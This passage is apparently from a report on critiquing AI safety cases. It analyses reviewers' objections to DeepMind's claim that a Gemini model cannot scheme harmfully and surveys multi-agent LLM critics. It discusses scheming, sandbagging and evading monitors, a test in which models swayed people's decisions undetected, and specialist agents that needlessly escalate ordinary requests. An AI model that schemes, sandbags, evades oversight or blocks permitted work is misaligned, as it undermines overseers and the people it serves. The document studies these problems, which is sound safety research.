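DeepMind's top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Elsewhere in the paper, DeepMind is more cautious, calling the model "almost certainly incapable" and discussing only harm from scheming. The reviewers asked DeepMind about this before starting their review, and understood that the broad wording was deliberate because DeepMind assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the case is partly a control argument, and tests of the model's stealth alone can't support it.

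DeepMind also doesn't define "severe harm" in the case, and in another paper it had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. A critic needs such a threshold because without one the author can dismiss any counter-example as not severe enough.

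The reviewers also couldn't tell what decision the case was for. They came up with 14 possible purposes, including supporting a deployment, encouraging other researchers and heading off regulation. Gemini's model card cites the case, which suggests that it had some role in deployment, but a later DeepMind safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory.

DeepMind hadn't provided a model of the deployed system either, so they drew one with eleven components.

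| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| People | Whoever sets the task; whoever reviews the work and can intervene |
| Orchestration | Agent software; assembly of prompts and context; memory |
| Model | The language model |
| Controls and tools | Access rules; access to tools; safety monitors; logs; incident response |

The reviewers slightly overstate their case when they say DeepMind tested only the language model, because they also describe some tests as running the model as an agent on a Linux computer. Still, the full system could have abilities that the model alone lacks. If an engineer pastes a description of the company's network into a prompt, the model doesn't need to discover that information itself, and agent software can combine several harmless steps into a harmful action.

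The setting was just as vague. DeepMind wrote that the case was about "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and makes products that billions of people use. DeepMind also expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. During that time, DeepMind's engineers would be trying to improve the models' planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful but could also make it better at scheming.

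### Counter-examples to a premise

DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph saying that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company.

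They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without any need for stealth.

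CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the premise as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly worried about sabotage. A saboteur has to know which change will do damage, and may have to explain it to a suspicious colleague. The review also mentions Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid huge unauthorised bets. That is a closer comparison, but because the trader hid the bets, it less clearly shows that stealth is unnecessary.

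DeepMind would need to reword the premise, and could probably repair it by saying which controls apply in this deployment and giving evidence that they stop deliberate sabotage.

The reviewers also looked for ways a model could cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a system close to live services. The assistant makes a plausible change, a colleague approves it, and the change later takes down Google Cloud for hospitals and airlines. The model needs only the ability to write code. The scenario challenges DeepMind's broad claim that the model couldn't cause severe harm, but not the narrower claim about scheming, since the assistant isn't hiding anything.

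DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that a misaligned model would need situational awareness to cause severe harm. But one of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that don't require it, such as a model exploiting flaws in how developers reward it. Finding this gap took reading the paper, not just confirming that it existed.

### Weak evidence about the deployed model

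Gemini did badly on most of the tests, and the reviewers didn't dispute its scores. They asked how much more likely those scores would be if Gemini lacked the dangerous ability than if it had that ability.

Failing stealth tests is weaker evidence that a model lacks stealth if a stealthy model would often fail them too. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks stealth, and that a model without stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure should raise the critic's estimate to about 90%. If a stealthy model would fail 60% of the time, because the tests don't suit it or because it is sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), a failure should raise the estimate only to about 61%.

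The reviewers decided not to publish numbers like these because they would have been too subjective. Instead they graded the evidence in words.

| Ability | Gemini doesn't reliably show it on DeepMind's tests | Gemini lacks it in real deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth at the level of top humans | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

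The situational awareness tests are a good example of why the reviewers gave such low grades. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted these nine as one kind of test, which left about three pieces of evidence instead of eleven. A model could also fail these tests because it gives up easily or is bad with tools.

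They found two of the five stealth tests especially informative: one in which the model has to cover its tracks and another in which it has to get past a monitoring system. They were inconsistent about two others, treating them as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim in one appendix and as weak evidence against it in another. DeepMind might have caught this if it had had a chance to reply to each point.

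The two reviewers who graded the evidence said that grading helped them look at it from different angles, but that the grades themselves weren't directly useful. That seems fair, since the finding about the nine similar tests is more persuasive than the word "weak".

### Building a counter-case

A list of defeaters can leave a decision-maker unsure how they fit together. A counter-case is a structured argument against the author's conclusion, with its own claims and evidence. Some counter-cases aim to show that the conclusion is false. The reviewers built three that aimed only to show that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion.

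In the first, they argued that the tests couldn't show that the model lacked dangerous abilities. They gave six reasons, including sandbagging, the narrow range of the tests and the limits of judging a model only by its behaviour, and said that any one of them would be enough if it were strong. This makes a counter-case much easier to establish than a safety case. If six independent reasons each had a 30% chance of being right, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was right. So the author can reasonably ask the critic to defend the strongest reason alone.

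Some of the reasons also set a standard that nobody could meet. The reviewers point out that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, DeepMind would need about three billion realistic trials without a failure. The reviewers also object that DeepMind has no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging, but no developer can currently prove that about a frontier model. These are good reasons to want evidence besides tests, but not to think that DeepMind's tests were worse than other companies'.

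The second counter-case concerns human oversight and builds on several doubts that DeepMind raised itself. AI systems work faster than people and produce more than anyone has time to review, and the people who check their work come to trust them too much. The reviewers also cited one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. This counter-case is probably the strongest of the three, because DeepMind's case depends heavily on oversight but offers little evidence about it.

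In the third, they argued that testing the product isn't enough without evidence about the organisation. For example, a company that updates a model after testing it needs a process for deciding when to test it again. Someone with a background in aviation or governance is more likely to raise this objection than a machine learning researcher.

### The first reading and the structured one

Four person-months is a lot of work, but many of the main problems were evident on first reading. When the reviewers pooled the doubts each had written down separately, these already included many of the points they later developed. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering spotted more at this stage.

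The structured reading produced 20 defeaters, each attached to a particular step of the argument, often with a suggested repair. DeepMind had already noted ten of them in its own paper. The reviewers count the other ten as new, including the objection that a pass mark was arbitrary. But elsewhere they quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", so the number of new defeaters may be nine. Five of the ten they count as new are versions of one important discovery, that the software around the model could provide what the model lacks or that the tests largely left this software out.

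The structured reading also missed things. At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to their first list and found four significant points that they hadn't developed:

- DeepMind asked whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated the ability as all or nothing, although a model might be partly capable.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
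- The case is described as an inability argument, but the discussion of human oversight makes it look like a control argument.

The last point should arguably have come first, because it determines what evidence DeepMind needs. DeepMind has done some work on the first point, though not in reply to the review. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* describes tests of whether a model will pursue its own goals when it has the opportunity.

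The paper doesn't include the full first list, so readers can't count how many of the 20 defeaters were on it. The same people also did both readings, so the second benefited from the first. The structured work clearly added detail, such as the nine similar tests and the half-reported citation. A client with less time could have several people read a report separately, send their combined doubts to the author, and pay for the detailed work only after the author has answered. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have done something similar, rejecting the case early and asking for the missing information.

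### How much the review establishes

The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was a research exercise, it's unreasonable to fault it for lacking a hazard log or numerical risk targets. The problems with the premise about oversight and with the similar tests would weaken the argument in either case. The reviewers praise DeepMind for setting out its argument and many of its weaknesses unusually clearly, and say the gaps reflect the state of the field.

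DeepMind had little part in the process. It clarified the top-level claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end, whereas METR put dozens of questions to Anthropic. The published review doesn't include DeepMind's answers to the individual defeaters. DeepMind may have some of the missing material internally, such as a definition of the deployment or a plan for oversight. If so, the fault is in what it published and not necessarily in what it did.

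Nobody has measured how many of the objections were correct. The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, which is a sensible way to counter an author's optimism but is also likely to produce false objections. They conclude that their review shows the value of outside scrutiny, and it does show that outsiders can find real gaps in a public safety case, such as the undefined harm and the contradicted premise. To know how reliable such critics are, someone would have to check all 20 defeaters against evidence that only DeepMind has.

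### Security specialists on governance frameworks

Governance specialists often support their conclusions by saying that an organisation follows a recognised framework. A security critic can ask whether following it would protect the system. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines this question for three frameworks: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI.

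Each researcher read the frameworks line by line, looking for advice that could weaken security if an organisation followed it exactly as written. They compared their findings and dropped any they couldn't agree on. Four outside experts then judged a selection, mostly the more serious findings, and each of these needed the support of at least three experts to be kept. The researchers reported 136 concerns.

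| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share | Share reported as "unaddressed" | Rejected by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% or 56% | 9 |
| ICO | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% | 2 |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% | 1 |

Many of the concerns are about vague wording. NIST, for instance, doesn't specify when a system "exceeds risk tolerances", so two organisations could follow the same advice and switch off a dangerous system at very different times. The ICO suggests that organisations map where their data goes, but doesn't require them to.

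The percentages are much less useful. The researchers define their "compliance-security gap" as the share of concerns that they rated high or extremely high. For NIST, that is 49 of 78, or 63%, but they report 69.23% in one place and 56.41% in another. The figures for the other two frameworks don't match the researchers' counts either, and one table swaps the NIST and ALTAI results. Even a correct figure wouldn't show how much risk a framework leaves unaddressed, because the researchers counted only the problems they found, not the risks the framework handles well.

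The experts' rejections are more informative. The researchers had objected that the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to enforce. The experts used their practical experience to correct this false objection, pointing out that an organisation could enforce the advice by documenting each consultation. The experts saw only some of the concerns, and the paper doesn't report how many, so their 12 rejections can't be turned into a rate of false objections. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't measure how many problems they missed.

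They illustrate the concerns with incidents including offensive posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and the Anthem data breach of 2015. Both happened before any of the three frameworks existed. The incidents show that vague rules or poor data protection can do damage, but not that an organisation following these frameworks would have had the same trouble.

The study also reviews general frameworks, not a governance report on one system. An organisation might follow NIST's framework and have excellent security for other reasons. The researchers say the problem is that organisations rely on the ICO's toolkit and ALTAI as if they were designed mainly for security, which they weren't. If the governance specialist assessing the benefits agent wrote "the office follows the ICO toolkit, so claimants' data is secure", the security critic should challenge that inference and ask which of the office's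 controls would stop someone from getting at the data.

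## AI models as assessors and critics

A client who can't afford three specialists and six critiques could use language models instead. In most experiments of this kind, the assessors and critics are copies of one model with different instructions, and researchers call each copy an agent. Debate between agents has helped them judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. On several other tasks, though, agents did as well or better when they couldn't see one another's work.

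### How agents review one another

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) uses a typical procedure. Its agents read about a request that someone receives at work and decide whether that person should cooperate, refuse, or escalate the request to a higher authority. Three specialist agents each get a role prompt, an instruction about what to look for. The policy specialist checks whether the request breaks a rule, the hidden-harm specialist looks for damage that isn't obvious, and the oversight specialist checks whether someone else has to approve it.

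Each specialist first answers alone, giving a label, a recommendation and a short reason. If the recommendations differ, each specialist sees the others' answers and may revise its own. The prompt for this round includes the warning "Do not change your output merely to create agreement." A fourth agent then reads the specialists' answers and makes the decision.

Like human specialists, these agents first make separate judgements and then exchange views. But all of them, including the policy specialist, have the same information. They revise their own answers instead of listing faults in someone else's, and the last agent makes the decision, which is more authority than a human critic normally has.

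The idea grew out of experiments between 2022 and 2024 in which models criticised their own and one another's answers. Early debates between models made them more accurate on factual and reasoning questions. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) surveys later research, which found that one well-prompted model often does as well as a group discussion and that debate doesn't reliably beat combining independent answers.

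### Judging whether a reply is harmful

*RADAR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best results for agent critics. Its system decides whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is safe, using a different model for each of four roles. A safety auditor (GPT-5) checks the reply against explicit rules, and a vulnerability detector (Grok-3) looks for danger that breaks no explicit rule. A counterargument critic (Llama-3.1-8B) then criticises both judgements and suggests changes. The auditor and the detector revise their judgements for up to three rounds, and an arbiter (DeepSeek-R1) gives the verdict.

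In one case, a user asks how to make a "magic water" that lets people "see their ancestors". The chatbot mentions a traditional drink called "prophet's tea" and suggests reading about herbalism. The auditor finds no forbidden keywords and calls the reply safe, while the detector recognises a euphemism for a drug and calls it unsafe. The critic objects that the auditor relied too much on keywords, and the auditor changes its verdict.

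Chen and colleagues tested several versions of the system on 800 difficult cases that people had labelled.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best of the four models, alone | 89.6% |
| All four models judge separately, then vote | 91.8% |
| All four debate without roles, then vote | 92.6% |
| All four debate in their roles, and the arbiter decides | 97.4% |

Chen and colleagues credit both the debate and the roles, but the debate without roles gained only 0.8 points over the vote, or about six cases in 800. The larger gain came when they added the roles, but they added the arbiter at the same time, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. They also chose the number of rounds using the same 800 cases, which probably inflates the full system's score a little.

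On three public datasets, the system beat the best single evaluator by about 5, 13 and 18 points. The paper's headline improvement of 28.87% is the relative change for the largest of these gains, from 61.3% to 79.0%.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit from debate in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*. A critic argues that a chatbot's reply is dangerous, a defender argues that it isn't, and a judge decides. The model Qwen3-14B plays all three roles. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 11,100 replies, mostly to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.57 without a debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three. Fourth and fifth rounds lowered it slightly.

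GPT-4o did even better judging alone, at 0.76, but cost about twice as much. The debate therefore let a small model nearly match a larger one, which is useful to someone checking millions of replies. A client with one important report would do better to start with the stronger model.

### Specialists who escalate too much

The specialists in DiscernBench didn't help on average. Sheshanarayana and Magar took 600 scenarios from public records, many of them accident investigations, and worded each scenario's request in four ways, such as neutrally or with false urgency. They tried three set-ups with eight models.

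| Set-up | Correct decisions | Needless escalation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist considers policy, harm and oversight; a final agent decides | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists exchange views; a final agent decides | 55.5% | 28.3% |

The last column is the share of cases that an agent escalated when it should have cooperated or refused. The majority decision of three human annotators was correct 96% of the time.

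These averages combine very different results from individual models. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73% with one agent to 55% with three specialists, while two of the weakest models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, gained 12 and 9 points. About half of the rise in needless escalation appeared with a single specialist, so just asking a model about harm and oversight seems to make it more cautious.

The researchers removed the exchange for three models to see what it contributed. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely changed with Phi-4, and rose by 11.3 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The test didn't isolate the exchange's effect, because the prompts without it also left out some warnings against excessive caution. Needless escalation hardly changed for any of the three models, though, so the exchange probably isn't its main cause.

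The final agent is a more likely cause. When the researchers ignored it and took a majority vote of the specialists' first recommendations, the vote was right about 60% of the time and escalated needlessly in about 15% of cases, averaged across the eight models. These figures exclude ties, which were common for some models.

Whether final agents followed a lone dissenter also depended heavily on the model and the recommendation. With Mistral-Small-24B, the final agent followed a lone recommendation to escalate 70% of the time and a lone recommendation to cooperate 0.2% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B had the opposite bias, following 80% of lone recommendations to cooperate and none to escalate. A client who lets a model combine several critiques therefore needs to know its biases, because it could adopt or dismiss a lone objection regardless of its merits.

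### Finding the cause of a failure

In POIROT, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ask a team of agents whose task went wrong to work out which agent or other component caused the failure. Each agent votes privately, and the system adds up the votes. The researchers varied what the agents did before voting, and ran the experiment with three models on three sets of cases. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as they added each step.

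| Step added | Short everyday tasks | Simulated clinic | Simulated trading firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent writes its own assessment | −3.0 | +12.9 | +16.0 | +8.6 |
| Each agent reads all the assessments | +0.3 | −2.0 | −36.9 | −12.9 |
| Agents question one another | +2.7 | −14.9 | +13.4 | +0.4 |

Almost all the harm from sharing assessments comes from the trading firm. Its records contain a striking but harmless oddity, a data feed that gives financial results from the future. Most agents mentioned the feed in their assessments, but they usually named the real culprit when they voted independently. Then they read a summary showing that many others suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed, and they added that agent to their votes. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of the votes kept the real culprit and added an innocent component. These votes were still partly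 right, but the group as a whole now often blamed the wrong agent.

The average therefore exaggerates how much harm sharing usually does. But real assessments also contain odd, minor details that everyone notices, such as a misdated log. The summary made things worse by listing the components that more than one agent had flagged. A client could leave out this list, and the researchers suggest testing whether that would help.

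Questioning was harmful in the clinic, where agents ended up blaming components that had worked properly. Its average effect was still slightly positive, because in the trading firm it partly reversed the harm caused by sharing.

Independent votes after a self-assessment were more accurate than a single outside evaluator for every model and set of cases. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the trading firm, for example, the votes were right 85% of the time, against 54% for the evaluator. However, the voting system was given the number of components to blame, whereas the evaluator returned its own list and sometimes reported no fault.

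### Debate compared with voting

If several agents do better than one, the improvement may come from having several answers rather than from discussing them. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these effects by giving five copies of a model the same questions from seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, one agent averaged 72%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without debate 76.9%.

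The vote's lead over the best debate comes entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote led by 2.5 points and would still lead by about 2 without the arithmetic test. So voting does at least as well as debate in these experiments, but the size of its advantage depends on the questions.

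Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate might not help. Suppose an agent has confidence p in the right answer, resting on a total weight of A, so that the right answer has a weight of pA. The agent sees answers from n others and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time somebody gives it. If the others are also right with probability p on average, the right answer gains np on average, and the agent's new expected confidence is

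(pA + np) ÷ (A + n) = p

Some debates will move towards the truth and others away from it, but on average they make answers neither more nor less accurate. A majority vote can improve accuracy. For example, if five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right 68% of the time.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. That fairly describes an agent that follows the crowd, but not an author who reads an objection, opens the attack log and finds that the critic is right. Choi and colleagues ran an experiment in which any agent that reached the right answer was stopped from changing it, which isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the answers. After five rounds, accuracy was 83% instead of 71%. Exchange is much more useful when agents can recognise a correct point, and the evidence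 attached to an objection in a critique is meant to help them do so.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added another control. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents. When the agents disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions: with no new information, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Agents changed 37% of their answers even with no new information. A researcher who looked only at the debate would have credited many such changes to the other agents.

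A majority vote of the agents was right 76.2% of the time at first, 77.35% after they had simply reconsidered, and also 77.35% after they had read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 of the group's answers and spoiled 107 others. It corrected about 10% of the wrong answers (the repair rate) and spoiled about 3% of the right ones (the damage rate). These effects cancelled out because the group had more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones. Critics of a report that is already mostly right face the same problem.

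### Agents that follow the majority

Conformity is the best-supported explanation for these failures. Hao and colleagues found that, of the agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29% switched to another agent's answer when they saw it without any reasons. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 created one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

The researchers also controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent got 89% of questions right with three correct peers, but only 14% with one. This is discouraging for cross-expert critique, where the most valuable objection may come from the one critic who knows about the missing appeal. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that debate can expose an error or suppress a correct minority view, and that existing methods can't detect which is happening.

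Agents can give in to a majority without losing the information behind their first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models after agents had yielded to a unanimous majority, and still found traces of the premise they had started from. Hiding an agent's earlier answer also changed how often it yielded, with the rate rising from 8% to 89% for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A client using AI critics should therefore keep each agent's first judgement in that agent's prompt and save a copy, since the agent's later agreement may not mean much.

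According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models adopt a wrong answer more often when the peers who agree on it belong to the model's own group, and less often when they belong to another. Telling a security agent that its critic comes from governance might reduce blind agreement, but it might also lead the agent to dismiss correct criticism.

### Invented faults

An agent told to look for a certain kind of problem tends to find one. In one DiscernBench scenario, an analyst asks a librarian at a security library for published government reports. Two specialists see nothing wrong, but the oversight specialist recommends escalating because the reports concern security. The final agent escalates, so the librarian would have had to ask a superior for permission to do an ordinary part of the job.

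When Sheshanarayana and Magar removed the oversight specialist, needless escalation fell from 42% to 23% with Phi-4 and from 8% to under 1% with Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 24% to 21% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is fairly direct evidence that the role itself produces false objections, at least in some models.

Plausible reasoning can also mislead an agent that had resisted the same answer without reasoning. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, 487 answers changed to match a peer's only when the agent could read the peer's reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were corrections and 166 were new errors.

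Vague criticism causes a different kind of damage. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, built a system in which agents review proposals for telescope time and an author agent revises them. When a reviewer didn't cite the passage it objected to, the author agent often changed unrelated parts of the proposal, including correct text. Revisions became more precise after the researchers required reviewers to quote the passage. The paper gives no figures for this, but the result supports requiring every critic to quote the claim it disputes.

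### One model in every role

Copies of one model often agree before any debate begins. The five agents that Hao and colleagues tested all gave the same first answer to 79% of the questions. When the agents disagreed, about half of those that kept a wrong answer had no peer with the right one, so debate couldn't have shown it to them.

Wang and colleagues noticed the same problem in preliminary tests, where extra reviewers mostly repeated what the others had written. They settled on two reviewers and had another agent combine their reports into a decision. They tested the system, which used Qwen-2.5-72B, on abstracts of successful Hubble Space Telescope proposals and on versions they had deliberately made worse.

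| Set-up | Accepted the real abstracts | Rejected the degraded ones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8% | 58.5% | 69.1% |
| Two reviewers and a combined decision | 80.5% | 48.2% | 64.3% |
| The same, with a check for errors in the reviews | 87.1% | 46.7% | 66.9% |

The paper emphasises the 87% figure, but a single reviewer had the best average. The full system mainly accepted more proposals, both good and bad.

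In another experiment, a single reviewer commented on each draft proposal and an author agent revised it. The reviewer's acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision. Since the same model wrote and judged the revisions, this may show only that the author agent learned from the comments what the reviewer would accept.

Using different models should help in principle, though different models also share many errors. The direct test would be to run the same roles once with copies of one model and once with several different models. Chen and colleagues used four models but didn't report that comparison. They found that models judging their own replies missed more unsafe ones than the full system did, but the full system also had roles and a debate, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using different models.

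### Comparisons at equal cost

An exchange between agents uses extra computation. A fair test would give the alternative the same amount, for example by having one agent reconsider or by collecting more votes, but few of these comparisons do.

| Comparison | Relative cost of the exchange | Result for the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and debate against a vote by the same four models (Chen and colleagues) | Up to 10 calls to a model, against 4 | 5.6 points better |
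| Three rounds of debate against none (Lin and colleagues) | 3.3 times as much | Agreement of 0.73, against 0.57 |
| Debate against JailJudge, a rival multi-agent system using the same model (Lin and colleagues) | 4% less | Agreement of 0.73, against 0.55 |
| Three specialists against one agent (Sheshanarayana and Magar) | 4 to 7 calls, against 1 | 3.6 points worse |
| Reading the other agents' assessments against not reading them, in the clinic and trading firm (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | 7–28% more | 19 points worse |
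| The best debate against a vote, with Qwen2.5-7B (Choi and colleagues) | At least twice as many calls | 3.1 points worse |
| Seeing others' answers against reconsidering alone (Hao and colleagues) | 1% more | 0.2 points worse |
| Seeing others' reasoning against reconsidering alone (Hao and colleagues) | 57% more | No difference |

The only gain at about equal cost is over JailJudge, but the two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the debate caused the gain. Lin and colleagues could test this by having their judge assess each reply several times without a debate, at the same total cost as the three rounds, and then taking a vote.

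By contrast, the exchange that used the least computation in Hao and colleagues' tests used almost exactly as much as reconsidering alone, and it brought no benefit. The agents in POIROT had slightly more computation when they read one another's assessments, and still did much worse. So debate may well help with harmful replies, but none of these experiments rules out that more independent judgements would help just as much.

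Many of these experiments used small or older models, and newer models may handle disagreement better. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, lost 49 points on the trading firm after its agents read one another's assessments.

### Single answers and whole reports

Most of these experiments score one answer to one question, such as whether a reply is safe, whether to escalate a request, or which component failed. A report on the benefits agent contains dozens of claims. Three critics could each find a different real fault in it, and a majority vote would discard all three faults because only one critic raised each. These experiments would also count an agent as wrong if it gave the report the wrong overall rating, even if it was the only one to notice that claimants can't appeal.

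Choi and colleagues tested one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and the scores hardly changed from round to round. But those scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so they are weak evidence of whether agents can find errors in a document.

AstroReview most closely resembles the review of a report, since its agents write itemised criticisms of a text. But they read only abstracts, because full proposals are rarely public. Wang and colleagues also had to leave out two planned stages that would have compared the proposal with outside evidence, as a critic checks a security report against its attack logs. In those stages, agents would have searched for earlier research and simulated the observations.

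The degraded abstracts were also an odd test of a critic. The researchers deleted and shuffled sentences and replaced exact details with phrases like "a space telescope", so an agent could do well by objecting to vague or disjointed writing. That skill wouldn't have helped it find the main fault in the security report on the benefits agent, which was an omission.

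## How critiques change reports and decisions

Suppose the governance critic is right that claimants cannot appeal when the benefits agent wrongly changes their records. Claimants are no safer until the office creates an appeals process, restricts the agent or decides not to use it. That won't happen if the security author doesn't respond to the objection, the summary leaves it out, or the person making the decision doesn't act on it.

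### From objection to decision

An author can accept an objection, rebut it, leave it open or ignore it. If nobody keeps a record, the last three look the same to a reader, because the report hasn't changed.

| Outcome | What to record | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The old and new wording, and whether anything besides the wording changed | Someone checks the repair |
| Rebutted | The evidence, the version of the system it applies to, and whether the critic withdrew | The objection stays closed until the system changes |
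| Left open | Both positions, what would settle the matter and what that would cost | The decision-maker sees both positions |
| Ignored | When the author received the objection, and that no answer came | The decision-maker sees the objection, marked as unanswered |

Accepting an objection can change the report without changing the system. If the security author adds the sentence "claimants have no route of appeal", the report is correct, but claimants still can't appeal. METR likewise dropped several objections after Anthropic revised its text, although the model was the same. An office that does change the system has to test it again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a company decides whether to release a model.

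Brundage and colleagues say that companies frequently update released systems without giving outsiders access for a new risk assessment. A rebuttal that was right about one version may be wrong about the next, so the record should include the version number.

The decision-maker should also record which objections influenced the decision, which ones they overruled, and why. For the benefits agent, they might write that the agent may change addresses but not bank details until the office has an appeals process. There can be good reasons to overrule an objection, but they need to be written down so that someone can check later whether they still hold.

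Some objections will still be open on the day of the decision, so someone has to decide in advance how to treat them. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticizes evaluators for letting companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, a claim counts as unsupported while anyone's doubt about it is unanswered. The first approach rewards report authors for leaving objections unanswered, while the second lets one critic delay a harmless tool by raising vague doubts. A reasonable compromise is to count an open objection against the report only if it could change the decision and the critic has given evidence for it.

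### Repairs and damage

Authors sometimes give in to false objections, so critique can make a report worse. Suppose a share *a* of the judgements in a report is right before critique. Critique corrects a share *r* of the wrong judgements (the repair rate) and spoils a share *d* of the right ones (the damage rate). The share that is right afterwards is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

With a repair rate of 50% and a damage rate of 10%, the results look like this.

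| Right before critique | Right afterwards | Highest damage rate that does no net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 33% |
| 80% | 82% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 86% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 88% | 2.6% |

The critic is equally good in every row. In a report with 100 judgements, 80 of them right, critique corrects 10 wrong judgements and spoils 8 right ones. If 90 are right, it corrects 5 and spoils 9, because there are fewer wrong judgements to correct and more right ones to spoil.

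Critique breaks even when the share of right judgements is r ÷ (r + d), which is 83% here. For the GPT-4o agents that read one another's reasoning, the break-even point was about 77%. About that share of their judgements was already right, so the exchange did not improve their overall accuracy.

So the better the first reports are, the more selective critique has to be. The author can do much of the selecting by checking each objection before changing anything, so this doesn't necessarily mean hiring fewer critics. Suppose this check stops four-fifths of the harmful changes but also, by mistake, a fifth of the useful ones. The damage rate falls to 2% and the repair rate to 40%. A report that starts at 90% then rises to 92% instead of falling to 86%.

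The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful. With 5 repairs and 9 new errors, critique is still worthwhile if the average mistake it repairs would have done more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average one it introduces. For example, stopping an attacker from redirecting people's rent money outweighs introducing a few errors in footnotes.

Counting wrong judgements also misses omissions. A report that never mentions appeals, for example, contains no wrong judgement about them. To include omissions, the client would have to list the questions the report should answer and count each missing answer as wrong.

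### How much authority a critic should have

The damage rate depends on the critic's powers as well as their skill. A critic might only give advice, or might be able to veto a decision on certain grounds or replace it. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compared two versions of these powers using AI models.

In Ali's experiment, one agent proposes one of seven options and a second reviews the proposal. In the first set of tasks, the options are policies, and seven imaginary people each have an ideal policy. The chosen policy must not be too far from what one protected person wants. The best policy that meets this condition is the one closest to everyone's wishes overall. In the second set, the options are portfolios of public projects. A portfolio must stay within a budget and cover enough of a protected group, and the best portfolio that meets both conditions is the one with the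 greatest public benefit.

Under full authority, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the decision. Under an "evidence gate", it becomes the decision only if the reviewer correctly shows that the original proposal breaks a binding condition and that the recommendation doesn't. A program checks the reviewer's figures against the task. The gate is therefore a veto on stated grounds that also requires a compliant alternative.

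Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so the only difference was the reviewer's authority. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the final decision was the best one when the gate replaced full authority. Each figure comes from 96 tasks.
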